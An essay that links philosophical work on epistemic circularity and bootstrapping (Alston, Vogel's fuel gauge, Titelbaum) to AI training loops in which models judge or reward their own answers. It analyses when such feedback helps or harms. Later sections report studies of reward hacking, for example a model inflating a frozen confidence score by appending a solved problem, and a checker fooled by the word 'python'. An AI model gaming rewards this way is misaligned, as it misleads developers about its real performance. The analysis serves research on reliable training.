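None of the premises is about reliability, so the argument is not premise-circular. Alston still finds three signs that anyone who uses the argument already assumes its conclusion. If they ask themselves why they are entitled to the premises, they have to answer that sense perception is reliable. If someone else challenges the premises and then each answer, they eventually have to give the same reply. And a person who really doubted that the senses are reliable could not rationally be convinced by the argument, because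 they would doubt every report in the list.

This dependence comes from the human situation, not from the argument's logic or the meaning of its words. A creature that could detect trees and goldfinches without any senses could use the same premises to test human eyesight without circularity. An argument is therefore epistemically circular only for those who must get its premises from the source being tested.

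### Can the premises be justified before the conclusion?

Alston next asks whether this circularity stops a person from justifying a belief by means of the argument. He lists four requirements:

1. The person is justified in believing the premises.
2. The premises, if true, are a good reason to think that the conclusion is at least likely to be true.
3. The person is justified in believing that the premises support the conclusion in this way. (Alston rejects this requirement but accepts it for the sake of argument.)
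4. Drawing the inference can give the conclusion some justification that it did not already have.

The track-record argument seems to fail the last requirement. If people need a justified belief that their senses are reliable before they can be justified in believing the premises, then anyone justified in believing the premises already has justification for the conclusion, and the argument adds none. And if every argument for the reliability of the senses has this defect, nobody could acquire that prior justified belief, so nobody would be justified in believing the premises either.

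Alston avoids this result with the principle that if someone believes something because it appears that way to their senses, they are justified unless they have an overriding reason to think otherwise. According to this principle, the woman at the window is justified in believing that there is a goldfinch outside because she seems to see one and has no reason to suspect a trick. She relies on her eyesight, but the principle doesn't require her to have a justified belief that it is reliable. So she can be justified in believing the premises first and then infer the conclusion from them.

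Alston argues against requiring the woman who seems to see a goldfinch to also have a justified belief that such appearances are usually correct. If the appearance is not enough without that belief, it is unclear why the two together should be enough without a further belief that the combination is reliable, and so on forever. At some point it must be enough that a condition holds, whether or not the person has a justified belief that it makes for reliability. Alston sees no good reason to deny that the appearance itself can be such a condition.

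This shows only that circularity alone does not prevent justification. The principle about perceptual beliefs still has to be true, and Alston thinks it can be true only if the senses are reliable. His defence therefore resembles Van Cleve's defence of Black's argument, which worked only if Black's rule was reliable.

A track-record argument can still be useful. Most people act all day as if their senses are reliable, without ever having put that thought into words. Alston calls this practical acceptance, and thinks the argument can turn it into an explicit belief supported by reasons. The argument can also reassure someone who relies on their senses but wonders whether they have any right to. But it cannot rationally convince a person who withholds even practical trust, because that person will not accept the premises. Alston considers this a minor limitation.

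Alston also considers someone who has noticed the circle and feels that the exercise is a charade. They may lose confidence and decline to draw the conclusion. If they draw it anyway, he thinks they are justified in believing it, whether or not they realise that they are justified.

Alston admits that people cannot show that all their beliefs are justified, including the ones they use as support, and that this is a serious loss. To show that her belief about the goldfinch is justified, the woman has to appeal to the principle about perceptual beliefs. To show that she is justified in believing that principle, she has to show that she is justified in thinking her senses reliable. If this was what she set out to show, her conclusion is now among her premises and her reasoning has become premise-circular. People have few basic sources of belief, so they return to their starting point after a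 few steps. Alston compares this to tying something down with a rope. People can tie down any belief, and the rope too, but they can never tie down all the ropes.

### Crystal-ball gazing

By 1993, Alston had become less satisfied with this defence. In *The Reliability of Sense Perception*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he complained that it was "to offer a stone instead of bread". If crystal-ball gazing is reliable, gazers can use its record to show that it is reliable, just as people can with their senses. But people who ask whether a source is reliable want to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones, and learning that any reliable source can pass this test does not help them do that.

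The encyclopedia suggests that the two positions are compatible because an argument can give someone a justified belief in its conclusion without convincing an audience that doubts its premises. This is probably part of the explanation, but Alston's complaint applies even without an audience. A person alone with a crystal ball, wondering whether to believe what they see in it, would get no help from learning that if the ball is reliable, its record confirms that it is.

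In his later work Alston therefore looked for something that could favour some sources over others, which he called "significant self-support". Internet Infidels gives the example that people can use perception and reasoning to predict and control physical events to a remarkable degree. *Practical and Epistemic Justification* sets out Alston's argument. When a society has an established practice of forming beliefs in a certain way, it is provisionally reasonable in practice to take part in it, and therefore also to regard it as reliable. Regarding it as reliable becomes reasonable without qualification if the practice has significant self-support and nobody can demonstrate that it is unreliable. This standard is fairly permissive, since Alston applied the argument to Christian mystical practice, in which people form beliefs about God from what they take to be experiences of God.

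Significant self-support is still epistemically circular because, as Alston pointed out in 1986, people use their senses to learn whether their predictions succeed. But the predictions can fail. Someone who judges by eye that a plank will bear their weight, and then falls into the stream, learns through their senses that they misjudged the plank. If the senses were badly unreliable, people would probably have many more such surprises. A crystal-ball gazer who asks the ball whether its earlier visions came true, and believes whatever it shows, runs much less risk of being shown wrong.

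### Roxanne's fuel gauge

In 2000 Jonathan Vogel described the case of Roxanne, whose car has a reliable fuel gauge. She has no evidence that the gauge is reliable and no other way to find out how much fuel is in the tank. In *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, Barnett (2013) tells the story over ten days. On the first day Roxanne sees that the gauge reads "full" and believes that the tank is full. From these two beliefs she infers that the reading is correct. On the second day the gauge reads "¼", so she believes that the tank is a quarter full and counts another correct reading. After ten days she has counted ten correct readings and no errors, and she concludes by induction that the gauge is reliable.

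This is a case of bootstrapping, and most philosophers agree that Roxanne has learned nothing about her gauge. Vogel used the case against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight is reliable, so she is justified in believing that the gauge reads "full". The gauge is reliable too, so by this theory she is justified in believing that the tank is full. A simple deduction and an ordinary induction then take her to the conclusion that the gauge is reliable. Reliabilists therefore seem committed to saying that she has good grounds for trusting it. Richard Fumerton had already objected to reliabilism on similar grounds in 1995: "You cannot use perception to justify the reliability of perception!"

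Roxanne did not know whether the gauge was reliable, and she still has no good reason to think it is. Alston could explain the weakness of a track-record argument by saying that it fails to persuade sceptics, but that does not fit her case because nobody is arguing with her about the gauge.

The problem does not depend on induction either. In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum changes the story so that Roxanne knows from the start that the gauge is either always right or always wrong. She could then deduce from a single reading that it is always right.

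Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects any theory, reliabilist or not, that lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know that the source is reliable, because they can then learn too easily that it is. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* discusses his example, in which his son wonders whether a table that looks red might be a white table under red lights. Cohen could answer that the table looks red, so it is red, so it is not a white table under red lights. But he would have given the same answer if it were a white table under red lights, because it would have looked the same.

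*The Problem of Easy Knowledge* describes a later version in which the son accepts that the table is red and is just curious how his father knows that the lighting isn't misleading him. Cohen could give the same answer, but it would be no better, even though the son has no doubts to overcome.

### A test that the gauge could not fail

Titelbaum explains what is wrong with Roxanne's procedure by describing a "no-lose investigation". In such an investigation, someone sets out to investigate a claim they are not yet justified in believing. They know in advance that they will end up justified in believing the claim if it is true, and that the investigation will not justify them in believing it is false. Titelbaum thinks no correct theory of justification would allow this, because an investigation can support a claim only if it could also undermine it.

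He illustrates the idea with a king who has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester, on pain of death, to entertain the court with tales of his conquests, telling true ones if the rumour is true and inventing convincing ones if it is false. The king hears tales of broken hearts all evening, and they all happen to be true. It would be absurd for him to conclude that the rumour is true, because he had arranged to hear such tales whether it was or not.

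Roxanne's arrangement is similar. Before she looks at the gauge, she can predict that she will record a correct reading every day, whatever it shows.

A calculation shows how much an independent check would help. Suppose Roxanne thinks it equally likely that the gauge always works and that it is broken and shows one of four levels at random. Suppose also that her brother uses and refills the car so irregularly that the tank is equally likely to be at any of those levels each time she looks. She was certain to count all ten readings as "correct" whether or not the gauge worked, so the odds are still even. If she had measured the fuel with a dipstick, a single mismatch would have shown that the gauge was broken. A broken gauge would have matched the dipstick about a quarter of the time, so each match would have multiplied the odds that the gauge works by four, and ten matches would have raised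 them to more than a million to one.

Vogel had considered this diagnosis and doubted it. The process by which people come to believe they are conscious could never lead them to believe they are not, yet they surely know that they are conscious. Titelbaum replies that conscious people always have justification for this belief, so there is no earlier time when they lack it and could begin a no-lose investigation. Roxanne, however, starts without justification for trusting her gauge and is supposed to acquire it.

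Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, imagines testing his colour vision by looking at cards across a room. The first card looks red, so he judges that it is red and counts this as a success. He does the same with the other cards. The test could still go wrong, for instance if the colours seemed to keep changing, so when this doesn't happen he gains a little evidence that his eyes work. But if red things always looked green to him, he would notice nothing unusual. Checking a source against itself can show that it is unstable, but will generally miss an error it makes consistently.

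### Which step is wrong?

It is hard to say where Roxanne's reasoning goes wrong. In *Bootstrapping in General*, Weisberg (2010) places the error in the final induction, which he compares to generalising from a small or biased sample. Under Weisberg's "No Feedback" rule, as Cohen explains it, someone who reasons from premises to an intermediate conclusion may not infer a final conclusion from it unless the premises support that final conclusion by themselves. The gauge's readings do not by themselves support its reliability, so Roxanne may not infer its reliability from beliefs she derived from those readings.

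If the rule applies to deductions, it has the awkward consequence that Cohen could know that a card looks red and is red, but not that the two colours match. This is because the card's looking red does not by itself support the claim that they match. If the rule applies only to inductions, it does not block the version in which Roxanne already knows that the gauge is always right or always wrong. Douven and Kelp, in *Proper bootstrapping*, think Weisberg's general ban is too broad and that modest restrictions would be enough.

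Cohen concludes that the colour test contains no faulty step, but that the person doing it gains nothing by carrying it out. Before he sees a card, he can suppose that it will look red, infer that it will be red, and conclude that if it looks red, it is red. If he is entitled to judge colours by how they look, he is entitled to this conclusion in advance. When he then looks at the card, he learns its colour but nothing new about his eyes. The drawback of this solution is that it gives him some justification for thinking that his colour vision works before he has observed anything. Cohen admits that this looks like a conjuring trick, but thinks that anyone who isn't a sceptic has to accept something like it.

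Barnett thinks Roxanne's mistake was to believe the gauge about the fuel in the first place, because she had no prior justification for thinking it reliable. He thinks she makes no special mistake by then using the gauge to check itself. He compares her with Raymond, who visits an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly, and fools answer at random. Raymond asks a stranger whether he is a knight and believes him when he says yes.

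Raymond does learn something, because a fool would have said no half the time. If he started out thinking the three kinds equally likely, the probability that the stranger is a knight rises from 1/3 to 2/5. But the probability that the stranger is a knave rises by the same amount, so the answer doesn't help Raymond tell the most reliable people on the island from the least reliable.

### How this differs from rule-circularity

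Roxanne's argument is epistemically circular because her premises about the fuel come from the gauge. It is not rule-circular in the way Black's was, because she uses induction from ten correct readings to show that the gauge is reliable, not that induction is. Black used induction to support induction, but his premises could come from ordinary observation.

Cohen reports an example from Vogel that distinguishes rule-circularity from bootstrapping. Suppose someone uses induction to make several predictions, independently verifies that they came true, and infers by induction that induction is reliable. This argument is rule-circular but not bootstrapping. If the person skips the verification and accepts each prediction as true because induction yielded it, the argument is also bootstrapping.

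Roxanne can repair her argument by using a dipstick, because it would give her the same kind of premises from another source. Better evidence about past predictions would not repair Black's argument, because he would still need induction to draw his conclusion. But if Black's rule had mostly failed, his observations would have shown it, whereas Roxanne would have counted ten successes with any gauge.

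Vogel draws the line differently. He thinks of perception as following rules, such as believing that a card is red when it looks red, so he treats bootstrapping as a form of rule-circularity. He proposes that nobody can use a rule to justify the belief that the rule is reliable, or any belief that supports this conclusion. Cohen objects that this forbids too much. The belief that the card is red comes from the rule and helps to support the rule's reliability, so the ban would prevent anyone from justifiably believing that the card is red.

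### The cost of refusing all such arguments

A natural response to Roxanne is to require people to know that a source is reliable before they trust it. This requirement leads to an ancient puzzle called the problem of the criterion. To know that a source is reliable, people must first know that some of its outputs are true, but under this requirement they cannot know that until they know the source is reliable. They can check it against a second source, as Roxanne can use a dipstick, but they must then establish that the second source is reliable. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people have only finitely many sources, so they must eventually return to one they have already used. The requirement would therefore leave them with no knowledge at all.

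*Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* (2013) draws a similar conclusion from the fact, noted earlier by Ramsey, that people have to use their memory to test it. If every argument of this kind were worthless, nobody could argue convincingly that anything is reliable, even a car.

Van Cleve argued in 2003 that any theory that rules out bootstrapping leads to scepticism. Reliabilists can therefore reply to Vogel that Roxanne does gain justification if her gauge is reliable, and that this is strange but better than having no knowledge. They can add that she could not use her argument to persuade a doubter or to answer a specific doubt about the gauge. These limitations do not explain why her procedure seems worthless even when nobody has raised a doubt.

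Titelbaum could accept bootstrapping if that were needed to avoid scepticism, but he finds no-lose investigations much harder to accept and describes several ways to avoid them. One is to accept scepticism. Another is to deny that people are always justified in believing what follows from their justified beliefs. Roxanne could then be justified in believing that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, but not that the reading is correct. A third is to hold that people can always tell when they lack justification. Roxanne could then notice at the end of her investigation that she still had no justification and infer that the gauge was broken, so the investigation could count against the gauge.

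Crispin Wright holds that people are entitled to trust a few fundamental processes, such as perception, without evidence, but need evidence before they trust something like a fuel gauge. This fits how most people treat eyesight and gauges, and it resembles the fair-treatment principle for rules. But if people are entitled to trust their senses from the start, they do not need a track-record argument to justify that trust.

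*Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* distinguishes foolish and dogmatic bootstrapping from a benign kind, in which someone uses a witness's own testimony to judge how reliable the witness is. This can be reasonable if the testimony is rich and the listener is critical, presumably because a long and detailed account gives an unreliable witness many chances to contradict themselves. Unlike Roxanne, the listener could therefore discover that their source is unreliable, but a witness who is consistently wrong could still fool them.

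## What makes a training loop circular, when it is not an argument?

Roxanne's procedure ends in a belief about her gauge, which can be true or false, whereas a training run ends in a new set of weights. The weights are not a claim, and nobody infers them from premises, so a training run cannot be circular in the way an argument is when it assumes its own conclusion.

People who call AI feedback circular may therefore be describing either the update, which is the change that training makes to the model, or the inference developers draw when they conclude that the trained model is now good. The update can be sound even when the inference is worthless. Similarly, a drug may cure patients even if the company's only evidence is the opinion of its own sales staff, who would have praised a useless drug just as warmly.

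What matters for the update is whether good answers tend to earn more reward than bad ones, regardless of whether anyone knows that they do. The developers' inference that the model is good depends on whether their evidence would probably have looked different if the model were bad.

The literature on language models uses the word "circularity" for both. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the primary challenge for self-critique. The survey cites evidence that models reason better with a separately trained critic than with their own criticism, and that self-correction suffers when the critic shares the blind spots of the model it criticises. The problem here is a shortage of information, because a model's critique cannot supply a fact the model lacks.

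*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that justification is circular when one model's statement determines whether another's counts as justified, and that a more capable judge would not help. This seems too strong. A second doctor's diagnosis can support the first's, and it gives stronger support if the second doctor is more skilled and has examined the patient separately. The paper is right on the narrower point that presenting a second model as an "expert" tool does not make its statements any more reliable.

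### Premises, rule, faculty and conclusion

The parts of a philosopher's circular argument have rough counterparts in both.

| | Update | Developers' inference |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Sampled answers with the judge's verdicts | "The judge accepted most of the new model's answers" |
| Rule | The training algorithm, which makes rewarded answers more probable | Induction from the sampled answers to future ones |
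| Faculty | The model in its role as judge | The same model, as the source of the verdicts |
| Conclusion | New weights | "The new model gives good answers" |

These terms apply to the training update only by analogy, but the developers' inference from the judge's verdicts to the quality of the model's answers is a real argument and can be circular in the philosophers' senses. It is premise-circular if the developers define a good answer as one that the judge accepts, because the conclusion then repeats the premise. It is not rule-circular, because no developer is trying to justify induction. It is epistemically circular if the model being assessed also supplied the verdicts.

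Braithwaite thought that the circularity in an inductive defence of induction was harmless. As *Is Epistemic Circularity Vicious?* quotes him, it arises only from "the inference-machine becoming self-conscious about the way in which it operates". He counted an inductive policy as effective if many of the hypotheses it had led to were unrefuted and had been confirmed by experience at least once, so observation tested what the policy produced. A model grading its own outputs seems to fit the quoted description, but the same weights produce both the answer and the verdict on it.

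This makes self-judging more like Alston's case, in which a faculty supplies the evidence for its own reliability. If the developers replace the model's verdicts with an answer key but keep the training algorithm, the rule that turns verdicts into weights, the circularity disappears, so it came from the source of the verdicts.

Some self-judging comes closer to rule-circularity. A model that reasoned by Haack's modus morons might use the rule both to solve a problem and to check the solution, so the check would miss the rule's errors. The result would still enter training as one more verdict, which an answer key could correct.

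The developers are better placed than the woman with the goldfinch because they can often read the answers themselves, run the program or look up the result. The model's judgment is therefore not what Alston calls a basic source for them. They lose this advantage when the only way to check an answer is to ask a model.

Alston also distinguished being justified in a belief from showing that it is justified, and thought circularity seemed more damaging than it was because people confused the two. Similarly, a training update can improve a model without anyone having shown that it did.

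### Two sorting questions

Two questions help sort training loops. Neither is a standard test, although the first is close to a distinction in the literature. In both, the model's "leaning" towards an answer means the probability it gives that answer.

1. Does the reward depend on anything besides the model's leaning towards the answer?
2. Could the loop have returned a verdict against that leaning?

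*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "intrinsic" rewards from "external" ones. An intrinsic reward comes only from the model itself, through its confidence in an answer or agreement among its samples. An external reward might come from running a program or checking a formal proof. The paper leaves aside general "self-rewarding" schemes, which are harder to classify because the judge may share every weight with the model in training, but it is also given a principle or a rubric and does a different task.

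The second question adapts Titelbaum's complaint about investigations that cannot go against the investigator. It is needed because a reward can depend on something extra that has no bearing on the point at issue. Suppose a judge compares each solution to a physics problem with the model's own most probable solution, and adds a mark if the solution states its units. The mark for units makes the reward depend on more than the model's leaning, but the judge will never prefer a different number, however wrong the model's most probable answer is.

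In the 2022 version of Constitutional AI, the judge read a principle along with the two answers, and it could prefer the one the model was less likely to give. Neither is true when the reward instead goes to whichever answer the model gives most often.

Both answers would also be yes for a coin toss, because its result doesn't depend on the model's leaning and often goes against it. The questions can therefore identify a loop that has no way of correcting the model, but they can't show that a loop will correct it, since that depends on how often the judge is right.

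### An invented example

Suppose that a model answers 30% of a set of puzzles about railway timetables correctly. The same model then judges its answers, accepting 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Why a model might recognise right answers that it often fails to produce is a separate question. The developers train the model on the accepted answers. For simplicity, suppose that the trained model then gives right and wrong answers in the same proportion as its training data.

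Out of 1,000 answers, 300 are right and 700 are wrong. The judge accepts 240 of the right ones and 140 of the wrong ones. Of the 380 accepted answers, 240 are right, so the new model is right about 63% of the time. In a second round of 1,000 answers, about 632 are right and 368 are wrong, and the judge accepts about 505 of the right ones and 74 of the wrong ones. The model is now right about 87% of the time, although no person has told it the answer to any puzzle.

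Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers are right. If the judge accepts half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, 150 right answers and 350 wrong ones remain. The share of right answers is still 30%, as it would be whenever the judge accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate.

Now suppose some of the puzzles involve a journey past midnight. The model usually fails to change the date, and it makes the same mistake when it judges answers to these puzzles, so it accepts 20% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. That means it accepts 60 of 300 right answers and 560 of 700 wrong ones. The model's accuracy on these puzzles falls from 30% to about 10% after one round, and to below 3% after two.

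Average accuracy can hide this. If one puzzle in ten crosses midnight, overall accuracy rises from 30% to about 58% in the first round, while accuracy on the midnight puzzles gets much worse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) gives a similar warning about automatic tests for computer programs. The tests it examined passed some wrong programs but still favoured right ones on average, and training did not make the wrong programs more common. It nevertheless concludes that averages are too coarse for checking a reward, because a judge that is harmless on average can still do harm in some cases.

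Finally, suppose the developers drop the judge and reward whichever answer the model gives most often. If the model gives the same wrong answer to a puzzle 70% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time, the wrong answer will almost always win the vote in a large sample. Training then makes that answer more common, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin.

He and colleagues give a formula for this. Let *m* be the share of the most frequent answer. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a penalty of strength β discourages the model from moving far from its previous version. The most that one update can raise the share to is

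m′ = m·e^(1/β) / (m·e^(1/β) + 1 − m)

This multiplies the odds of the winning answer by e^(1/β). If β is about 0.72, the factor is 4, and the wrong answer's share rises from 70% to 90% and then to 97% over two updates. Real updates usually move only part of the way, but He and colleagues prove that if the same answer keeps winning and its share keeps growing, the share approaches 100%. Accuracy on the puzzle therefore approaches zero.

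The same reward works well if the errors are scattered. If the right answer has 30% of the votes and seventy different wrong answers have 1% each, the right answer wins, and the same formula raises accuracy from 30% to 63% and then to 87%. The procedure cannot distinguish this case from one where a wrong answer gets the most votes. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the second case as a self-reinforcing loop and finds that the most frequent answer is wrong much more often on harder problems.

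### The condition for improvement

The example follows a general rule. Let *r* be the share of answers that are right, *a* the probability that the judge accepts a right answer and *b* the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The judge accepts a share A = ar + b(1 − r) of all answers, and ar of these are right. After one round, the share of right answers is therefore r′ = ar/A. Subtracting *r* gives

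r′ − r = r(1 − r)(a − b) / A

If the model gives some right answers and some wrong ones, and the judge accepts some of them, everything on the right-hand side except (a − b) is positive. Accuracy therefore rises if the judge is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, falls if it is less likely to, and otherwise stays the same. If *a* is greater than *b*, accuracy rises even when the judge comes from the same model as the answers and makes many mistakes.

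Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach the same condition for a widely used method of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. They write *J* for the difference between the two acceptance rates, which is 0.6 in the example. If *w* is the share of wrong answers, their simplest equation is

dw/dt = −η(J/σ)·w²(1 − w)²

Here η sets the speed of training and σ measures how much the rewards vary. Wrong answers disappear when *J* is positive and become dominant when it is negative. Rad and colleagues tested this by training a small model to write Python programs and corrupting the rewards by known amounts. Accuracy on new problems rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative.

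Both formulas give no change when every answer is wrong, because even a perfect judge would then have no right answer to accept. This kind of training can make a rare right answer common, but only if the model already produces it sometimes.

Harmlessness has no answer key, and it comes in degrees. *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* (Young, 2026) derives a similar condition for such qualities, in a simplified model where preferences are directions in a space of possible answers. A small amount of training on the judge's preferences helps if they correlate positively with true safety. In Young's toy example, the model's own preferences start almost unrelated to safety, with an agreement of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. Training with a good constitution raises this to about 0.63, and training with a bad one lowers it to about −0.40.

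### Errors that a model can learn

The rise to 87% in the second round depended on the judge making fresh mistakes each round. Suppose instead that it always accepts the same wrong answers, perhaps because they contain a plausible-looking table. After the first round, these are the only wrong answers the model gives. If the judge also always accepts the remaining right answers, it now accepts everything. Accuracy then stays at 63%, and *J* falls from 0.6 to zero even though the judge is the same.

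*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty rewards and concludes that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. Models can tolerate many random errors. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model still rose from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. Unlike the midnight puzzles, the reversed questions shared no feature that the model could learn to recognise. But a different model collapsed when only 30% of the questions were reversed, although by the simple formula it should only have learned more slowly.

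Errors that a model can learn to provoke do more damage. In another study in the survey, the checker for arithmetic problems accepted any answer that contained the word "python", so the model could earn the reward without getting the arithmetic right. After training, the model solved 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct checker.

A judge that shares weights with the model it judges is unlikely to make only random errors, because a misconception that produces a wrong answer can also make that answer look right. So *J* has to be estimated separately for different kinds of question, and again as training changes the answers. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the judge's errors on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

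### What a rising score is worth

Developers often don't know *a* or *b*, but they do know how many answers the judge accepts. It is tempting to treat a rise in this approval rate as evidence that the model has improved. In the example, the approval rate changes in one round by

A′ − A = r(1 − r)(a − b)² / A

This is the formula for accuracy with (a − b) squared. A square is never negative, so the approval rate rises whenever the two acceptance rates differ, whichever is larger.

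| | Accuracy at the start and after each of two rounds | Judge's approval rate at the same points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 30%, 63%, 87% | 38%, 58%, 72% |
| Equal acceptance rates | 30%, 30%, 30% | 50%, 50%, 50% |
| Midnight puzzles | 30%, 10%, 3% | 62%, 74%, 78% |

Developers who look only at the approval rate are in Roxanne's position. They can predict before training that it will not fall, so they cannot learn from a rise whether the model has improved. They would conclude that it had improved on both the ordinary puzzles and the midnight puzzles, and they would be right only about the ordinary ones. Experiments with self-agreement rewards have produced the same combination of rising reward and falling accuracy.

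The reward can also mislead when the update does no harm. In one study that Gupta and Joshi surveyed, lax tests for computer programs raised the training reward by more than 8 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems.

The developers need an independent check, such as marking a sample of answers against the printed timetable. Out of a hundred midnight puzzles, they would find about ten right answers after the first round, down from thirty before it.

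## Which AI feedback loops assume their own conclusion?

A premise-circular argument lists its conclusion among its premises. Developers are unlikely to openly use such an argument to defend a language model, but they come close when they reward a model for agreeing with itself, judge it by the score they trained it to raise, or cite its approval of the principles they trained it on. Rewarding self-agreement is the best studied of these practices and has the strongest defence.

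### Rewarding the majority answer

The simplest self-agreement reward is a vote, in which the model answers the same question many times and a script rewards every answer that matches the most common one. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models this way on questions from well-known tests, without using the correct answers. For each question, they drew 64 answers to find the most common one, then trained on 32 of those answers.

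A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 questions from an American school competition. On MATH-500, a collection of 500 competition problems, it improved from 46.7% to 83.4%, close to its score after training on the correct answers. The method did not help on graduate-level science questions, where the same model's score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. A smaller model gained 45 points on the easiest MATH-500 problems but only 17 on the hardest.

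These gains are puzzling because the votes were often wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the winning answer was correct for only 37% of the questions. Yet Zuo and colleagues found that 92% of the rewards were correct, because the wrong answers were so scattered. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers to a question, of which 17 are the same and the other 83 are all different. Majority voting wrongly rewards the 17 but correctly gives the other 83 no reward, so 83% of the rewards are correct even though the winning answer is wrong.

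A high percentage of correct rewards can hide a harmful training signal. On the example question, training could only make a wrong answer more common. *TRUER* (2026) reports an audit of a small Qwen model trained by voting on MATH-500. Late in training, rewards given to wrong answers made up 82% of the remaining reward errors.

### From early gains to collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used a similar reward on larger sets of questions. With two of the sets, the model did about as well on new problems as a model trained on correct answers. With a harder set of about 17,000 problems, its accuracy on new problems roughly matched that model's at first, peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, and then fell sharply as the reward jumped. The researchers found that the model was writing almost random text followed by nearly the same final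 answer to every question.

A model can earn this reward in full by giving the same stock answer to every question, because its answers to each question then always agree. Learning to solve the problems would also make its answers agree, but a stock answer is easier to learn when the problems are hard.

A study by He and colleagues compared five rewards based on a model's agreement or confidence and found the same rise and fall, though the rewards failed in different ways. When they rewarded the probability of the whole answer, the model wrote too little, because every extra word lowers that probability. When they rewarded low uncertainty per word, it began to repeat itself. Training with voting lasted longer, but it collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings they could find. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to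 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In another run, the accuracy of the model's answers fell from 44.0% to 2.4%.

Whether training collapses depends heavily on the number of questions. In experiments by He and colleagues, training did not collapse with 32 or 128 questions, but the reward consistently diverged from accuracy with 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a model trained on few questions soon settles on an answer to each, after which the reward provides no further training signal. A steady supply of new questions would keep pushing the model towards a strategy that earns reward on all of them. This probably helps explain why Zuo and colleagues, who trained on small test sets, got such good results.

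Developers can avoid the worst of the collapse by stopping training early enough, but they need some correct answers to know when to stop. Shafayat and colleagues found that answers to 1% of the problems were enough to locate the peak in accuracy, which they could not have found from the reward because it was still rising. They also delayed the collapse by training only on the easiest third of the problems, and made training more stable by taking all the votes from the original model instead of the one being trained.

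Gupta and Joshi conclude that stabilisers without any outside signal can postpone collapse but cannot correct a consensus that is systematically wrong. They also cite an experiment that added an outside signal by requiring the majority answer to pass a proof check in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. On average, the results matched those of training on correct answers.

### Rewarding confidence

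Training can also reward a model for its confidence in its own answers. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) measured this confidence with a score they call self-certainty. The score is zero when the model assigns every possible next word the same probability, and it rises as the probabilities move away from that even spread. The only reward was the average score over all the words of an answer.

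A 3-billion-parameter model was trained on 7,500 mathematics problems without the correct answers. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for the same model trained with the correct answers. Its score on one programming test also rose, from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training with the correct mathematical answers had not improved programming.

Some gains of this kind are weak evidence that confidence tracks truth. A smaller model in the study went from 0.2% to 71.1% on a test of school arithmetic. Its first score was so low because it answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, and it learned to write normal answers in training. It could probably do much of the arithmetic already.

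When the researchers measured confidence with a frozen copy of the original model, the model in training learned after about 100 steps to inflate its score by adding a second, already solved problem to the end of its answer. The frozen copy assigned very high confidence to the solved problem, which raised the average confidence while accuracy on the real problems collapsed. This did not happen when the scoring model changed along with the model in training, but Gupta and Joshi report that other researchers saw collapse in longer runs even then.

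Freezing the reward signal helped in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments but hurt in Zhao and colleagues'. The likely reason is that a frozen vote rewards one fixed answer to each question, so the model can't raise its reward by changing the text around that answer. A frozen confidence measure scores any text, so the model can look for text that gets a higher score than it deserves.

### Rewarding labels that fit together

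Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, looked for agreement across a whole set of judgments. Their method gives a pretrained model a list of claims, such as proposed answers to questions, and searches for the set of true and false labels that fits together best. The score of a set of labels is

U = αP − I

*P* measures how well the model can predict each label from all the other labelled claims. Formally, it is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to the labels. *I* counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one question both labelled true, and α sets the balance between *P* and *I*. The search starts from a few random labels, usually eight. It then labels one claim at a time, repairs any contradictions, and usually keeps the change only if the score improves. Finally, the researchers train the model on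 the labels.

An example from the paper shows where the information comes from. It pairs the claim that lying is more harmless than honesty with the claim that honesty is more harmless than lying, and does the same for cheating on software tests and writing correct code. The rule against contradictions requires one true claim in each pair but doesn't determine which. Labelling lying and cheating as more harmless is therefore as consistent as labelling honesty and correct code as more harmless. The model produces the second set of labels because it has learned from human text how people use the word "harmless".

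Training on these labels gave an accuracy of 90.9% on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, compared with 92.0% for training on correct labels. The model also learned to pick the more helpful and harmless of two responses. It matched the majority view of four people 68.0% of the time, compared with 65.5% for a model trained on the labels of individual crowdworkers. Since people supplied the standard in that test, the evidence for the method was not circular.

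The evidence was less independent when Wen and colleagues trained a whole assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet in this way, because the scores came from a reward model that Anthropic had built on Claude 4 Opus. The assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

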